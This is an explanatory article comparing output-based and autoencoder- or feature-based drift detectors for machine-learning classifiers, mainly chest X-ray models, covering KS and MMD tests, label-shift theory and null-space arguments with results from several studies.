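# Adding autoencoder features to output-based drift detectors

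## What do output-based and feature-based drift detectors compare?

A machine-learning classifier keeps receiving new data after it is trained. *Distribution shift*, or *drift*, is a difference in distribution between this new data and the data on which developers validated the classifier. Drift detectors are statistical tests for this difference, and many do not need labels (correct answers) for the new data. An output-based detector compares the classifier's predictions on the old and new data, while a feature-based detector compares short numerical summaries of the inputs themselves.

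Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, tuned a classifier on 10,000 chest X-rays taken in the first half of 2016 at Trillium Health Partners, a three-site hospital system in Mississauga, Ontario. The classifier takes a frontal X-ray and returns a probability for each of 14 findings, including pneumonia. From March 2020, COVID-19 changed the classifier's inputs in two ways. Hazy patches in both lungs, previously uncommon, became frequent, and public health rules kept many patients with other illnesses away. Radiologists could hardly miss these changes, but a new scanner or a slow change in who lives nearby would be much harder to notice.

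The direct check would be to measure the classifier's accuracy on recent patients. The hospital receives new images every day, but it may not have labels for them. Kore and colleagues point out that a diagnosis can take days, weeks or months to settle, and that paying people to annotate images may cost too much. Software that extracts labels from medical records can also start making mistakes when the patients change.

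### Three kinds of shift

In *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis*, Dombrowski, Prenner and Kainz (2024) classify shifts by which part of the joint distribution $P(x,y)$ changes, where $x$ is an input and $y$ is its label.

In *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs $P(x)$ changes while the relation between input and label, $P(y\mid x)$, stays the same. For example, when a hospital replaces its scanners, the image quality changes, but any given image still warrants the same diagnosis. A change in the age or sex of the patients is usually covariate shift too.

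In *prevalence shift*, also known as label shift, the frequency of each class $P(y)$ changes while the appearance of each class, $P(x\mid y)$, does not. Suppose that a certain opacity appears in 80% of patients with pneumonia and in 10% of those without. If one patient in ten has pneumonia, an X-ray with the opacity indicates pneumonia with probability 0.47. If an outbreak raises the share to three in ten, the same X-ray indicates it with probability 0.77. The images of sick and healthy lungs look as they always did, yet the best prediction from an image has moved. (Some definitions, including the formula in Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, hold $P(y\mid x)$ fixed instead. Their experiments resample images by label, which matches the usual definition.)

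*Concept shift* is a change in $P(y\mid x)$ while $P(x)$ stays the same. Dombrowski and colleagues give the example of patchy "ground-glass" opacities, which a radiologist might have labelled bacterial pneumonia before 2020 and COVID-19 pneumonia afterwards. Neither an output-based nor a feature-based detector can find a pure concept shift, because both compute everything from $x$, whose distribution has not changed. However, real events seldom cause only one kind of shift, and the pandemic caused all three at once.

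### From images to short vectors

*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) describes the procedure that later work on hospital data largely follows. The monitor keeps a *reference sample* representing normal conditions and collects a *target sample* of new inputs. It reduces each input in both samples to a short vector, then runs a two-sample test on the two sets of vectors. The test returns a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if both samples came from the same distribution. If the p-value falls below a threshold fixed in advance, commonly 0.05, the monitor raises an alarm.

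How the target sample is selected depends on the setting. For the COVID-19 period, Kore and colleagues compared 500 images from a 30-day window with 500 from an earlier one, with a 30-day gap between the two. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment* also applies the same procedure to electronic health records, using a rolling 14-day window chosen partly because the average hospital stay in that cohort was just under two weeks.

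The reduction step matters because two-sample tests tend to lose power in high dimensions, and the raw pixels of a 224 by 224 X-ray form a vector of 50,176 numbers. Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014), in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*, demonstrated the loss with two Gaussian distributions whose centres lay one unit apart along a single axis. As they added dimensions in which the two did not differ, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a widely used distance between samples of vectors, detected the difference less often, and no choice of its settings prevented the decline. An earlier experiment by Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, had suggested that dimension did little damage, but the centres in that experiment differed along every axis, so each new dimension added evidence. A real shift may resemble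 either case, since a noisier scanner changes nearly every pixel and a small lesion changes only a few.

Rabanser and colleagues measured the benefit of dimensionality reduction on MNIST and CIFAR-10, two standard collections of small images. With 200 target images, an MMD test's detection accuracy across a range of simulated shifts was 0.32 on raw pixels and 0.45 on 32 features from a trained autoencoder. With 1,000 images, the accuracies were 0.55 and 0.59, so the advantage was mostly in small samples. But many different images map to the same short vector, so after reduction the test misses shifts that change the images but not their vectors.

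Output-based detection, usually called *black box shift detection* (BBSD), summarizes each input as a short vector of the classifier's predicted probabilities. The classifier already produces these, so the summary takes no extra computation. At Trillium, each X-ray gets 14 numbers. Training pushes a classifier to keep the information that separates its classes, so its outputs respond to changes in the mix of diseases.

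The other summary comes from an *autoencoder*, a neural network that learns to reproduce its input after squeezing it through a narrow middle layer, the bottleneck. An encoder $\phi$ turns the image $x$ into a short vector $\phi(x)$, and a decoder $\psi$ turns that vector back into an image. Training adjusts both to make the squared reconstruction loss as small as possible:

$$\min_{\phi,\psi}\ \sum_i \lVert x_i-\psi(\phi(x_i))\rVert^2 .$$

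The loss is the sum of the squared differences between each pixel and its copy. After training, the monitor doesn't need the decoder. It compares only the vectors $\phi(x)$, called the *autoencoder features*. The loss doesn't use diagnoses, so these features reflect the general appearance of an image rather than any particular disease. Kore and colleagues used an autoencoder trained on four large X-ray collections. It turns an image into a 4 by 4 grid with 512 numbers at each position, and averaging over the 16 positions leaves 512 numbers per X-ray.

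Some feature-based detectors don't use an autoencoder. Roschewitz and colleagues mainly use *self-supervised encoders*, networks that learn to summarise images without labels, here by matching altered copies of the same image. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) use 64 principal components, the directions of greatest variation, from an internal layer of the classifier. Evidence from these features applies to autoencoders only by analogy.

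### The two-sample tests

The *Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test* compares two samples of a single number. Let $F_{\text{ref}}(z)$ be the fraction of the reference sample at or below the value $z$, and $F_{\text{tar}}(z)$ the same fraction for the target sample. The test statistic is the largest gap between them:

$$D=\sup_z\,\lvert F_{\text{ref}}(z)-F_{\text{tar}}(z)\rvert .$$

For example, suppose five reference patients have predicted pneumonia probabilities of 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.60, and five new patients have 0.15, 0.40, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.90. At $z=0.30$, four of the five reference values are at or below $z$, but only one of the five new values is. The gap is $0.8-0.2=0.6$, and no other $z$ gives a larger gap, so $D=0.6$. With five patients in each group, chance alone produces a gap of 0.6 or more about 36% of the time, so the monitor raises no alarm. With 50 patients in each group,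 the same gap would have a p-value of about 0.00000001.

*An Artificial Neural Network for Nasogastric Tube Position Decision Support* describes a network that analyzes chest X-rays and a monitor that combines the KS test with a random forest, an ensemble of decision trees. The p-value was 0.41 without drift and fell below 0.001 when the images came from a different manufacturer's equipment.

A vector of 14 probabilities requires 14 KS tests. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 51%. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the threshold by the number of tests, so with $K$ tests and an overall threshold $\alpha$, the monitor raises an alarm only if the smallest p-value is below $\alpha/K$. With $\alpha=0.05$, this threshold is 0.0036 for 14 outputs and roughly 0.0001 for 512 autoencoder features. The correction is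 valid however the tests depend on one another, but it is conservative, especially when many of the numbers carry the same information.

KS tests also examine each number in isolation. If two features used to rise together and now move in opposite directions, each may keep its old distribution, and no KS test will notice. MMD compares whole vectors. It starts from a *kernel*, a function that scores how similar two vectors are, usually the Gaussian kernel

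$$k(u,v)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert u-v\rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

which equals 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart. For reference vectors $u_1,\dots,u_m$ and target vectors $v_1,\dots,v_n$, the unbiased estimate of the squared MMD is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}^2=\frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}k(u_i,u_j)+\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}k(v_i,v_j)-\frac{2}{mn}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{n}k(u_i,v_j).$$

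The estimate of squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is the average similarity within the reference sample, plus the average similarity within the target sample, minus twice the average similarity between the two. If the samples come from one distribution, the terms cancel on average, and the estimate can be slightly negative. With a Gaussian kernel, the true MMD is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

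The bandwidth $\sigma$ determines how close two vectors must be to count as similar. The statistic shrinks towards zero when $\sigma$ is tiny, because every vector resembles only itself, and also when $\sigma$ is huge, because all vectors look alike. As a compromise, Gretton and colleagues set $\sigma$ to the median distance between points in the pooled sample, and most drift studies have kept some form of that rule. Reddi and colleagues found that this rule of thumb gave the best power in their Gaussian experiment but not in a similar one with a different distribution and kernel.

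An MMD value means little without knowing how large it gets by chance, and a *permutation test* supplies that knowledge. The monitor pools the two samples, deals the vectors at random into two groups of the original sizes, and computes MMD again. After $w$ such shuffles, of which $b$ gave a value at least as large as the real one, the p-value is

$$p=\frac{b+1}{w+1}.$$

Badea and colleagues, for instance, compare 200 reference X-rays with 200 new ones and shuffle 999 times. If 24 shuffles match or exceed the observed value, $p=(24+1)/(999+1)=0.025$ and the monitor raises an alarm. The smallest p-value they can obtain is 0.001. The added ones count the actual grouping as one of the possible groupings, and *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves that the formula is exact when the shuffles all give distinct groupings and none repeats the original. Many software packages leave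 the ones out and report $b/w$, which can be zero and so pass any Bonferroni threshold, however strict. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) warns that leaving them out raises the rate of false alarms, and that the error is most worrying when the p-values are then corrected for multiple tests.

KS tests and MMD can each be applied to outputs or features, and studies pair them differently. Kore and colleagues run MMD on both outputs and features. Roschewitz and colleagues run KS tests on outputs and MMD on features, so a gap between their two detectors may come partly from the choice of test and not only from the choice between outputs and features.

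### Errors, and the single odd image

A detector can raise a false alarm or miss a real shift. Its *false alarm rate* is the probability of an alarm when there is no shift, and the threshold $\alpha$ is meant to cap it. Its *sensitivity*, or power, is the probability of an alarm when a given shift is present. Researchers estimate sensitivity by simulating many pairs of samples with a known shift between them, running the test on each pair and calculating the fraction that raise an alarm. The estimate applies only to that shift and sample size. Gretton and colleagues show that at a fixed sample size no two-sample test can guarantee good sensitivity against every possible difference.

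The cap on false alarms depends on conditions that a hospital can easily break. A permutation test assumes that any image could have landed in either group. In one mammography collection, each examination has four images of the same patient, so Roschewitz and colleagues shuffle whole examinations, because shuffling single images would have inflated the false alarm rate. The rate is therefore worth measuring on data without a shift. Badea and colleagues did this for two classifiers, with 30 pairs of clean samples each, and their feature-based and output-based detectors each gave one or two alarms in 30. That is consistent with a nominal rate of 5%, but two alarms in 30 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 22%.

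Both kinds of detector compare samples rather than individual inputs. An X-ray taken upside down is an outlier, and the sensible response is to distrust the classifier on that one image. Dombrowski and colleagues contrast this with drift, where the response concerns the whole model, such as retraining it or withdrawing it from use. A sample can shift without containing any strange images. If the share of patients over 65 doubles, for example, every X-ray may still look ordinary. A few very strange images may also barely change the overall distribution of a sample of several hundred. Rabanser and colleagues ran KS tests on classifier outputs with 200 target images, and detection accuracy was 0.60 when a simulated shift affected half of the data but 0.28 when it affected a tenth. They suggest that outlier detection may be the better tool for shifts that affect such a small fraction of the data.

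## Why do a classifier's outputs detect so many shifts on their own?

In several comparisons, tests on a classifier's outputs have detected more shifts than tests on richer summaries of the images, even though the outputs discard nearly everything about an image. A short proof explains why for prevalence shift. For other shifts, the evidence is experimental and varies with the test, the data and the sample size.

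### The argument for prevalence shift

*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) begins with a pneumonia classifier trained in August on data in which 0.1% of patients had the disease. For several months it flags about 0.1% of new patients, and then one week in January it flags 5%. The classifier has not changed, so the X-rays must have, and an outbreak would explain it. The paper proves that under prevalence shift, the distribution of predicted classes changes if and only if the distribution of true classes does.

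Write $p$ for the reference distribution, $q$ for the target distribution and $\hat y$ for the predicted class. Prevalence shift leaves the appearance of each class alone, so the classifier makes each kind of mistake at the same rate as before:

$$q(\hat y=i\mid y=j)=p(\hat y=i\mid y=j).$$

Averaging over the true classes gives the share of inputs that the classifier now assigns to class $i$:

$$q(\hat y=i)=\sum_j p(\hat y=i\mid y=j)\,q(y=j).$$

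The fixed rates $p(\hat y=i\mid y=j)$ form the *confusion matrix* $C$, with one column for each true class and one row for each predicted class. The same equation holds for the reference data, with $p(y=j)$ in place of $q(y=j)$. Subtracting one equation from the other shows that the change in the predicted shares is $C$ times the change in the true shares. If $C$ is invertible, any change in the true shares therefore changes the predicted shares.

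For example, suppose that a classifier flags 80% of patients with pneumonia and 10% of those without. If the share of patients with pneumonia rises from 10% to 30%, the predicted shares go from

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.8&0.1\\0.2&0.9\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.1\\0.9\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.17\\0.83\end{pmatrix}\quad\text{to}\quad\begin{pmatrix}0.8&0.1\\0.2&0.9\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.3\\0.7\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.31\\0.69\end{pmatrix}.$$

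The classifier reports disease in 17% of the reference sample, although the true figure is 10%. This error doesn't matter, because the monitor only compares the classifier's outputs on new data with its outputs on the reference sample. The monitor can also use the classifier's true positive rate (0.80) and false positive rate (0.10) to calculate the new prevalence: $(0.31-0.10)/(0.80-0.10)=0.30$.

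A poor classifier still satisfies the theorem but needs far more data. For example, a classifier that flags 55% of sick patients and 45% of healthy ones also has an invertible matrix, but the same outbreak raises the share of patients it flags only from 46% to 48%. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, detecting the shift 80% of the time at a 5% significance level takes about 140 patients per sample with the good classifier and about 9,800 with the poor one.

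Lipton and colleagues showed this on MNIST by removing images of the digit 5. With half of the 5s removed, a KS test on the outputs of a small neural network had more power than a kernel test on the raw images, and nearly as much as an ideal test that used the true labels. With 80% removed, the test had much more power when the network was trained for five passes through the data than when it was trained for one.

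### Where the guarantee stops

The matrix is not invertible if the classifier treats two classes alike. Suppose it recognizes pneumonia well but guesses at random between bacterial and viral cases. The columns for the two causes are then identical, and if viral cases replace bacterial ones one for one, the predicted shares don't change. The matrix is also not invertible if the classifier never predicts a rare class, since that class's row contains only zeros. In that case Lipton and colleagues suggest using the predicted probabilities, because the rare class's probability may rise on its members even when another class always has the highest probability.

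The proof also assumes that every class in the new data appeared in the reference data. A classifier validated in 2016 would have no column for COVID-19 in its confusion matrix, so the theorem cannot be used to predict how an outbreak would change the classifier's outputs.

Most importantly, the proof requires each class to look the same as before, and a new scanner breaks that condition. Suppose the scanner makes the classifier in the example flag 20% of healthy patients instead of 10%, while the prevalence stays at 10%. The flagged share rises from 17% to 26%. The monitor rightly raises an alarm, but the formula would estimate the prevalence at 23%, wrongly suggesting an outbreak.

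The alarm is still valid because inputs with the same distribution always produce outputs with the same distribution, so a real change in the outputs means the inputs have changed in some way. But inputs can also change without changing the distribution of the outputs. An output-based detector also can't detect pure concept shift, in which the correct labels for the inputs change but the inputs' distribution doesn't. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulated such a shift in a table of 22 features. The shift made a classifier substantially worse, but none of three families of input monitors gave a reliable alarm.

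For shifts other than prevalence shift, the theory allows for a classifier's outputs to detect the change but does not guarantee it. How often they do has to be measured experimentally.

### The experiments in *Failing Loudly*

Rabanser and colleagues ran the comparison that most later work cites. They used MNIST and CIFAR-10, which have ten classes each, and trained a ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on each. They then altered 10%, 50% or 100% of the test images, or of one class, in several ways:

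- They added random noise with a standard deviation of 1, 10 or 100.
- They rotated, moved and enlarged images by small, medium or large amounts.
- They made adversarial images, in which tiny changes to the pixels push the classifier towards a wrong answer.
- They removed images of class 0, which is a pure prevalence shift.
- They combined a medium image change with the removal of class 0, or with the removal of every class except 0.

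Each detector compared the altered images with clean ones at a threshold of 0.05. The candidate summaries included the classifier's ten probabilities (*soft outputs*) and its single predicted class (*hard outputs*). Four others reduced each image to 32 numbers: principal components, random projections, a trained autoencoder, and an untrained autoencoder whose weights were left at their random starting values. Another detector was a *domain classifier*, a network trained to tell reference images from target images. The researchers repeated everything over five random splits of the data. The fractions of shifts detected with the main summaries were as follows.

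| Summary of each image | KS tests, 100 images | KS tests, 500 images | MMD, 100 images | MMD, 500 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft outputs | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| Trained autoencoder | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Untrained autoencoder | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| Principal components | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| Random projections | 0.27 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Raw pixels | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.44 |

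Soft outputs ranked first at every sample size with separate KS tests but fell behind both autoencoders with MMD, so the study doesn't support a general claim that outputs beat features. The best output-based detector did beat the best feature-based one at 100 and 500 images, but the two were level at 10 and 20. At 10,000 images with KS tests, the lead of soft outputs over the untrained autoencoder shrank to 0.79 against 0.77.

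The study does not explain the reversal, but the way the outputs are distributed may be the reason. An accurate classifier gives most images a probability near 1 for one class and near 0 for the rest. Outputs for images of different classes are then far apart, while those for images of the same class almost coincide. The median distance, which sets the MMD bandwidth, is therefore large, and a drop in confidence from 0.9999 to 0.99 has little effect on MMD. A KS test depends only on the order of the values, so it can detect such a drop easily. Outputs also need a smaller correction for multiple tests, because there are ten numbers to test instead of 32. The opposite may hold for autoencoder features if a shift moves many of them slightly, because MMD can add up small movements that would not be significant in any single KS test.

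Training the autoencoder added almost nothing on these small images. The trained version did better with KS tests at 100 images, but the untrained version did at least as well in the other three columns of the table. An untrained autoencoder only compresses each image in a random, nonlinear way, so most of the benefit came from having a short summary of the image.

Hard outputs detected 22% of the shifts with 100 images and 40% with 500, roughly half to two-thirds of the rate for soft outputs. The theorem concerns predicted classes, but in practice much of the sensitivity comes from the probabilities, which can change well before any predicted class does. The domain classifier scored about the same as hard outputs, partly because it needs half of the images for training.

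### Which shifts the outputs detected

The averages hide large differences between kinds of shift. For 500 images, the study's best output-based detector compares with its best feature-based detector like this:

| Shift | Soft outputs, KS tests | Untrained autoencoder, MMD |
|---|---|---|
| Noise, standard deviation 1 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Noise, standard deviation 10 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| Noise, standard deviation 100 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
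| Small image change | 0.63 | 0.47 |
| Medium image change | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Large image change | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| Adversarial images | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| Class 0 removed | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Medium image change, class 0 removed | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| Medium image change, only class 0 left | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The shift that the theorem covers was among the hardest to detect. Tests on the outputs detected the removal of class 0 images in only 7% of runs with 100 images and 70% with 10,000. The theorem guarantees that the outputs will differ, but not by how much. Removing a tenth of the images in one of ten equal classes lowers that class's share from 10% to about 9%, which is too small a change to detect reliably in a few hundred images.

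Outputs did far better on changes in appearance, although they have no guarantee of detecting them. A network trained on upright digits gives less confident probabilities for tilted ones. Adversarial images are the extreme case because they are designed to change the outputs while barely changing the pixels. In *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026) reran part of the study without the classifier outputs. With 1,000 images from CIFAR-10, KS tests on raw pixels never detected the adversarial shift, and MMD detected it in 7% of runs. In the original study, soft outputs detected it in 83% of runs across the two datasets, which implies at least two-thirds on CIFAR-10 alone. For the three methods repeated in the rerun, the results deviated from the published figures by an average of 0.03 to 0.05, which suggests that the published figures are sound.

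The autoencoder had an advantage only on noise. With just ten images, it detected the strongest noise in half of the runs, while the outputs detected it in 17%. This suggests that the two signals could complement each other, but the evidence is weak. Each figure in the table comes from 30 runs (two datasets, three fractions and five splits), so 0.27 against 0.13 means eight alarms against four. The five splits also reused the same training data, so we can learn little from them about how a different classifier or autoencoder would perform. Rabanser and colleagues never gave a detector both signals, so their results cannot show whether a combination would have detected more shifts.

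The experiments showed that a detected shift need not harm the classifier. COIL-100 is a collection of photographs of 100 objects from many angles. When the reference sample held views from 0 to 175 degrees and the target sample held views from 180 to 355 degrees, the tests found a clear difference, but the classifier was equally accurate on both. The tests also found a shift between the official training and test images of MNIST, which many researchers had treated as samples from one distribution. The handwritten 6s in the training set lean slightly further to the right, and this difference did no harm either.

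### Hospital records and other newer tests

MNIST and CIFAR-10 are easy by current standards, and rotating images by 40 degrees does not resemble how a hospital's patients change. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) is the largest clinical study to choose classifier outputs for shift detection after comparing them with alternatives. It covers 143,049 patients admitted to general medicine wards at seven Toronto hospitals between 2010 and 2020. A recurrent neural network used 91 variables, including laboratory tests and transfusions, to predict every 24 hours whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks.

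To choose a detector, the researchers added noise to the records or swapped features, then compared several reductions and tests, without including an autoencoder. Classifier outputs with MMD outperformed principal components, kernel principal components (a nonlinear version) and random projections. Their preference for MMD is consistent with the earlier study, because a model that predicts only death or survival has in effect one output and so avoids the difficulties with ten probabilities.

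On real data, this detector found shifts between age groups, between patients admitted from different kinds of institution, and after changes in how often one hospital ordered two blood tests. It found no shift between men and women. It raised no alarm for the pandemic as a whole, but the rolling window revealed a shift in April 2020, during the first wave. The shifts it found came with a decline in at least one of two standard measures of predictive performance, and retraining the model after an alarm worked better than at fixed intervals.

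One negative result is hard to interpret. In 2015, two of the hospitals replaced their test for troponin, a protein that indicates heart damage, with a more sensitive version, but the detector did not flag a shift. The new test may have barely changed the recorded values, or it may have changed them in a way that had little effect on the model's outputs. A feature-based detector running alongside might have distinguished these cases, but the study does not report one.

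Outputs did less well in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025), which compared eight detectors on three shifts known to make a classifier worse, using at most 50 new inputs and a false alarm rate of 10%. On slides of lymph node tissue from different hospitals, outputs detected the shift 87% of the time with 50 inputs. On heart disease records from different hospitals, they detected it 46% of the time, while a domain classifier detected it 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of photographs collected to resemble CIFAR-10, outputs detected the shift 12% of the time, barely above the false alarm rate.

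However, using features did not reliably solve the problem. A detector that measures distances in the classifier's internal features scored 89% on the slides and 66% on the heart records, but only 4% on CIFAR-10.1, where the domain classifier also scored 4%. The detectors that worked on CIFAR-10.1 look for disagreement between several models. The best of them caught 83% of the shifts, but it has to train new models during monitoring.

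Outputs are a common starting point in other fields too. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) uses KS tests on a classifier's scores for its main experiments and separately evaluates MMD on internal features for a subset. Testing raw inputs instead can cause false alarms. Pullu and colleagues monitored 11 columns from a table of 137.5 million rows at Trendyol, a Turkish online retailer, after adding artificial shifts. KS tests on each column raised an alarm in every window, shifted or not, because columns resembling identification numbers always differed from the reference. Such columns would not affect the outputs of a classifier that had learned to ignore them, although the study did not test any classifier's outputs.

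The same filtering can hide changes that a monitor should report. In tests on chest X-rays with altered images, Badea and colleagues detected 97% of the shifts using principal components of a classifier's internal layer, but only 52% using the classifier's raw output scores.

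## Which shifts can leave a classifier's outputs unchanged?

A classifier maps many different inputs to the same output, so the images can change a great deal while every prediction stays the same. Some of this insensitivity is deliberate. For example, a pneumonia classifier should give the same answer whether an X-ray is slightly brighter or darker.

Networks discard far more than that. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) demonstrated this with an image classifier that can be run backwards. Its final vector holds the class scores and a remainder that does not affect the prediction. The researchers combined the scores from one photograph with the remainder from another, then ran the network in reverse to produce the matching image. It looked like the second photograph, but the classifier gave it exactly the same probabilities for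 all 1,000 classes as the first. A gradual search found images that approximately reproduced this effect on an ordinary network, so it does not depend on the reversible design.

If every image in a target sample were a double of this kind, no test on the outputs could distinguish the sample from the original at any sample size. Researchers construct such doubles in the laboratory, and a hospital may never receive one. Examining the last layer of an ordinary classifier shows more exactly which changes do not affect its outputs.

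### The null space of the last layer

Most image classifiers end in a linear layer. The earlier layers turn the image into a vector of features $h$, and the last layer computes

$$z=Wh+b.$$

The entries of $z$ are the *logits*, raw scores that the classifier then converts into probabilities. The matrix $W$ has one row for each output and one column for each feature, and $b$ adds a constant to each output. The *null space* of $W$ is the set of vectors $\delta$ for which $W\delta=0$. Adding such a vector to the features has no effect on the logits:

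$$W(h+\delta)+b=Wh+W\delta+b=Wh+b.$$

The probabilities and any decisions based on them stay the same too.

For example, a classifier with three features and one output might have $W=\begin{pmatrix}1&2&2\end{pmatrix}$ and $b=-3$. An image with features $(1,1,0)$ gets a logit of $1+2+0-3=0$, or a probability of 0.5. The vector $(2,-1,0)$ lies in the null space, because $2-2+0=0$. Adding it gives the features $(3,0,0)$, and the logit is again $3-3=0$. The vector $(0,1,-1)$ also lies in the null space, as does every linear combination of the two. The output therefore depends only on the features' component along $(1,2,2)$, so shifts in the two dimensions perpendicular to that direction leave it unchanged.

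In general, the dimension of the null space is the number of features minus the rank of $W$ (its number of independent rows). A classifier with 1,024 features and five independent outputs has a null space of 1,019 dimensions. *Outlier Detection through Null Space Analysis of Neural Networks* (Cook, Zare and Gader, 2020) applies the same argument to every layer that maps its input to fewer dimensions. In one illustration, the network cannot distinguish a picture with heavy noise added from the clean original.

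A classifier that chooses one class from several has one more direction in which features can shift without changing its probabilities. It uses the softmax function, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. *The Geometry of Multiclass Classification* (Beggas, 2026) notes that adding the same constant to every logit leaves those probabilities unchanged. With 512 features and ten classes, the probabilities therefore depend on at most nine directions. In a chest X-ray classifier that computes a separate probability for each finding, adding the constant does change the probabilities.

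An output-based detector also misses some changes outside the null space. If two equally large groups of patients exchanged scores, every patient's score could change while the distribution of scores stayed the same.

Unmanipulated photographs also differ in the directions that outputs ignore. In *ViM*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) looked for outliers among images given to a classifier of everyday photographs. When the outliers were pictures of textures, a score based on how far an image's features pointed into the null space ranked an outlier above an ordinary image 95.5% of the time, better than scores based on logits or probabilities. Feature scores of this kind did worse on photographs of plants, probably because those images call for fine distinctions between classes. The study tested individual outliers, not drift, but it is some evidence that the null space matters in practice.

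### An experiment with inert changes

Badea and colleagues tested the argument by constructing a shift inside the null space. They used two public DenseNet-121 chest X-ray classifiers, one trained on CheXpert and the other on MIMIC-CXR, both large collections of chest X-rays. Each network computes 1,024 features and has 18 outputs. They analyzed five of the outputs: atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue), an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs, consolidation and edema. The test images came from a third collection, ChestMNIST.

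To build the inert change, the researchers started with the direction $v$ along which the features of the reference X-rays varied most. They then subtracted the part of $v$ that affects the outputs:

$$v_{\text{null}}=v-W^{\mathsf T}(WW^{\mathsf T})^{+}Wv.$$

The symbol $+$ denotes the pseudoinverse, which equals the ordinary inverse when the rows of $W$ are independent. In the small example, $WW^{\mathsf T}=1+4+4=9$. If $v=(9,0,0)$, then $Wv=9$, the subtracted part is $(1,2,2)$, and $v_{\text{null}}=(8,-2,-2)$. Adding $v_{\text{null}}$ changes the logit by $8-4-4=0$.

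They added a multiple of $v_{\text{null}}$ to the features of every X-ray. Its size was a quarter, half or all of the typical distance between an image's features and the average. They used each of these three sizes on two networks, for a total of six interventions.

In the strictest version, the change had to preserve all 18 outputs, not just the five. Seven of the outputs, including those for emphysema and nodules, have weights that are practically zero, so the full matrix had rank 11 and its null space had 1,013 dimensions. Those seven outputs never vary, so monitoring them with separate KS tests would add no information and would lower the Bonferroni threshold from 0.0045 to 0.0028.

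No output changed by more than about $4\times10^{-14}$, which is rounding error. An MMD test on 64 principal components of the features raised an alarm in all six interventions, and an MMD test on the five logits raised none. The logit result follows from the algebra, but the feature result does not, because a test can detect a change only if it is distinguishable from the ordinary variation between patients.

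Such a change is large but not unrealistically so, judging by the feature test's MMD values. They ran from 0.04 to 0.74, in the upper part of the range of 0.001 to 0.80 that the researchers obtained by altering the images themselves. The result also did not depend on a specially favourable starting direction. In 30 further tests of changes that preserved the five outputs, built from several other components or from random directions, the feature test gave the smallest possible p-value every time.

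The feature test also has a null space, because it keeps only 64 of the 1,024 dimensions and cannot detect a change confined to the other 960. Badea and colleagues built six changes that were confined to those 960 dimensions and also preserved the five logits. The feature test missed all six, and every p-value was at least 0.55.

### Altered images

The inert changes were made to features, and perhaps no X-ray would produce them. The main experiment therefore altered the images. There were ten kinds of alteration, each at three strengths:

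- brightness, contrast and gamma (a nonlinear change in the grey levels);
- random noise, blur and reduced resolution;
- rotation by 3, 7 or 12 degrees;
- a blank patch over 5%, 10% or 20% of the image, in the centre;
- darkening towards the edges;
- a mixture of brightness, blur and noise.

With two networks, this gave 60 comparisons. The feature test raised an alarm in 97% of them and the logit test in 52%.

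The logit test detected stronger alterations only slightly more often, catching 45% of the mild ones and 55% of both the medium and the strong ones. The feature test detected 90% of the mild ones and all of the medium and strong ones. The gap persisted at stricter and looser thresholds, and a rerun with only 16 principal components still detected 92%. Both tests raised few false alarms on unaltered images, so false alarms do not explain the gap.

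The choice of test may explain part of this result. Both detectors used MMD, and in the *Failing Loudly* experiments, KS tests on a classifier's probabilities detected far more shifts than MMD did. KS tests on these outputs might have detected more than 52% of the alterations, although no test on them could have detected the inert changes. The 60 comparisons repeat ten kinds of alteration and are far from independent, so the two percentages describe only this collection of alterations.

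### How much of the change reached the outputs?

The researchers had each X-ray before and after alteration, so they could measure how its features moved and split the movement into two parts. One part lies in the *row space* of $W$, the directions that can change the logits, and the other lies in the null space. In the small example, $(9,0,0)$ splits into a row-space part, $(1,2,2)$, and a null-space part, $(8,-2,-2)$. Their squared lengths are 9 and 72, so one-ninth of the squared change can affect the output.

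If 1,024 features move in a random direction, the expected share of the squared change in the row space of five outputs is $5/1024$, or about 0.5%. For the median alteration, the share was 13.5% in one network and 12.6% in the other, more than 25 times as much. Unlike the inert alterations, ordinary ones move the features disproportionately towards directions that the classifier uses, perhaps because training makes the features vary most in those directions. Even so, about 87% of the squared change had no effect on the five logits.

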